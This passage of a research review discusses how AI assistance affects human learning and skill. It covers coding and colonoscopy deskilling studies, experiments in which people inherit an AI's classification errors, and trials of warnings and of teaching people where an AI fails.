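Other studies have found similar losses. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students with AI scored 89% on a coding assessment and students without it scored 69%, but only 48% of those with AI could accurately recall a line of their own code immediately afterwards, compared with 85% of those without. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, while people who had not asked solved 3.86, though weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask.

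However, AI assistance does not always reduce learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that a study session without AI raised students' test scores by 1.02 standard deviations, and that access to AI during the session raised them further by about a quarter of that amount. Some of the benefit remained a week later. Students who had used AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test, but when the researchers excluded rule-breakers, the gain from AI was still between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the rule-breakers.

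The type of help may explain why results differ. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), an overview of this research, describes what appears to be the same study. Students who asked the AI to explain concepts kept their gains after they stopped having access to it, while those who used it to generate text did not. The overview also describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help reduced later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. People chose what to ask for in both cases, but the pattern fits the nutrition experiments, where people could not choose their help and learned from explanations only when they were not also given an answer.

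### Colonoscopies with and without AI

Professionals might lose a skill if an AI does part of the work. In colonoscopy, doctors look for growths in the bowel that could become cancerous, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at colonoscopies that experienced Polish doctors performed without AI, comparing those from before their clinics began using AI routinely with those from after. According to Sánchez, the share in which they found at least one adenoma, a type of precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

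The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else could have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the AI was introduced (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because they were busier.

A Norwegian trial did not find a lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp (a growth) of 5 millimeters or more.

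| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved significantly with AI. After the AI was gone, their odds of finding a polyp were 1.03 times their original odds (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34), and the experienced doctors' odds were 0.93 times their original odds (0.76 to 1.12), allowing for differences between doctors. The drop in the Polish study corresponds to a ratio of about 0.73, just outside both intervals, although the studies counted different growths.

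Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect in Poland could be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided performance, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. But the Norwegian trial also lacked a group that never used AI. The less experienced doctors had almost two years of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them performed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies in that phase.

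Both studies measured how well doctors find growths without AI, not how well they notice growths the AI misses. Doctors need to be able to find growths themselves to notice the AI's misses, but they may look less carefully when using AI.

### Repeating an AI's errors after it is gone

People can learn an AI's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) showed this with a task in which people diagnosed a made-up disease from images of dark and light cells. For half the participants, a mostly dark sample meant the patient had the disease, and for the rest, a mostly light sample did. A fictitious AI labeled each sample "positive" or "negative" and was always right except on samples with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which it always mislabeled.

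The first experiment tested only whether people followed the wrong labels. Among 169 students, those with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten 40/60 samples, compared with 0.69 for those without it. In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples with or without the AI, and then everyone classified 25 more without it. People who had used the AI got 35% of the 40/60 samples wrong while they had its labels and 18% wrong afterwards. People who never had the AI got 6% wrong in the first stage and 5% in the second.

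The third experiment tested whether doing the task alone first would protect people. Its 197 participants had the AI for either the first 40 samples or the last 40.

| Order | Errors on 40/60 samples, first half | Errors on 40/60 samples, second half |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Alone first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who began without the AI classified 93% of the difficult samples correctly, but once it was turned on, they made as many errors as people who had used it from the start. Knowing how to do a task is evidently not enough to make people notice an AI's mistakes. Practice may have made the fact-checkers more accurate on their own, but greater accuracy alone may not lead people to overrule a wrong verdict.

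People may have kept making errors without the AI because they were slow to start paying full attention again, or because they had learned a new rule from its labels. Vicente and Matute favor the second explanation, partly because errors hardly fell after the AI was removed in the third experiment. People who had used the AI also classified 3.72 out of five new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells in the direction of its errors, compared with 2.65 for people who had not yet used it. In the second experiment, however, errors fell by about half as soon as the AI was gone, so some errors seem to have depended on seeing its labels.

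The task could show only the harm of learning from the AI, because people working alone made almost no errors on the samples it labeled correctly. In a harder task, people might learn enough from an AI's correct answers to become more accurate overall, while still picking up some of its mistakes.

### Warning people about errors

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether warnings prevent people from following an AI's mistakes and learning them. In each of three experiments, people classified 60 samples with the AI and 25 without it. The AI was wrong on one type of sample, which made up a sixth of the total.

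In the first experiment, 175 students received different descriptions of the AI. One group read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third received no accuracy figure. In the second experiment, with 198 people, everyone read that AI could help reduce human error. Half also read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated these messages with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never used the AI.

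The table shows error rates on the type of sample the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the instructions.

| Experiment and message | With AI | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2, general warning | 17% | 14% |
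| 3, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3, general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3, general warning, never used AI | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stating an AI's error rate works better than stating its accuracy. The group told the error rate did better on average than the group told the accuracy, but the difference was not significant. The clearest difference was between the group told "20% wrong" and the group given no figure, and it was significant only in the second half of the period with AI. The general warning reduced errors significantly in the second experiment.

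In the third experiment, the warning made little difference while people were using the AI. Afterwards, unwarned people made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while warned people did not. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning reduced inherited errors. But warned and unwarned people did not differ significantly from each other, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction in later errors runs from 0 to 18 percentage points. The three experiments together give stronger evidence of a lasting benefit, because in each one warned people later made between 9 and 14 percentage points fewer errors than unwarned people.

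The third experiment does not show why a warning would help more afterwards than during assistance. Perhaps people kept following the AI's label while it was on the screen because it was easier to take in than the cells. Once the label was gone, they had to look at the cells again, and those who had read the warning may have relied less on the AI's earlier labels. The warning also did not identify which samples to check.

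In the third experiment, 81% of the unwarned group said they had noticed the AI making errors, and they estimated its error rate at 19.3% on average, close to the true 16.7%. Yet they misclassified 35% of the samples that the AI got wrong. The AI's errors were all on one type of sample, so anyone who had recognized the pattern could have caught every one.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Knowing where an AI fails should be more useful than knowing how often it fails. Suppose an AI gets 80 out of 100 two-option cases right, and 12 of its 20 errors are among 15 cases of a type that people can recognize. Someone who reverses its answer on those 15 cases and accepts it on the rest will get 89 right, because they correct 12 errors and reject only three correct answers. If they instead judged the 15 cases themselves, and were right on half of those the AI got wrong and 70% of those it got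 right, they would still get about 85 of the 100 right.

Early research examined whether people can learn the patterns in an AI's errors. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people work repeatedly with a simulated AI and learn from the results. People worked with it better when its errors followed a simple, consistent pattern. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022) chose examples to show people where an AI was and was not reliable at answering questions about texts. People who drew the right lessons from the examples then performed better, but they may have been more capable to begin with, so this result does not show how much the teaching helped. Both studies emphasized overall performance rather than accuracy when the AI was wrong.

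A classroom study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), gave programming students AI code with deliberate bugs. Many students said the activity helped them practice reading, tracing and repairing code, and some said it taught them that AI needs human oversight. About 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-generated code. These are students' impressions, so they do not show whether the students became more accurate when the AI was wrong. Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes an AI assistant normally makes, in which case students could become better at debugging without learning where to distrust the assistant.

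Earlier failures can also make people more careful in general, as one early wrong diagnosis did in the spacecraft simulation. To test whether people have learned where an AI fails, researchers would need to give them new cases of the type it gets wrong, mixed with cases it gets right, and compare their accuracy with that of people who had seen the same number of randomly chosen examples. If they did better on the cases the AI got wrong, without doing similarly worse on the others, that would show they had learned the pattern. They might have to learn a new pattern whenever the developer updates the model.
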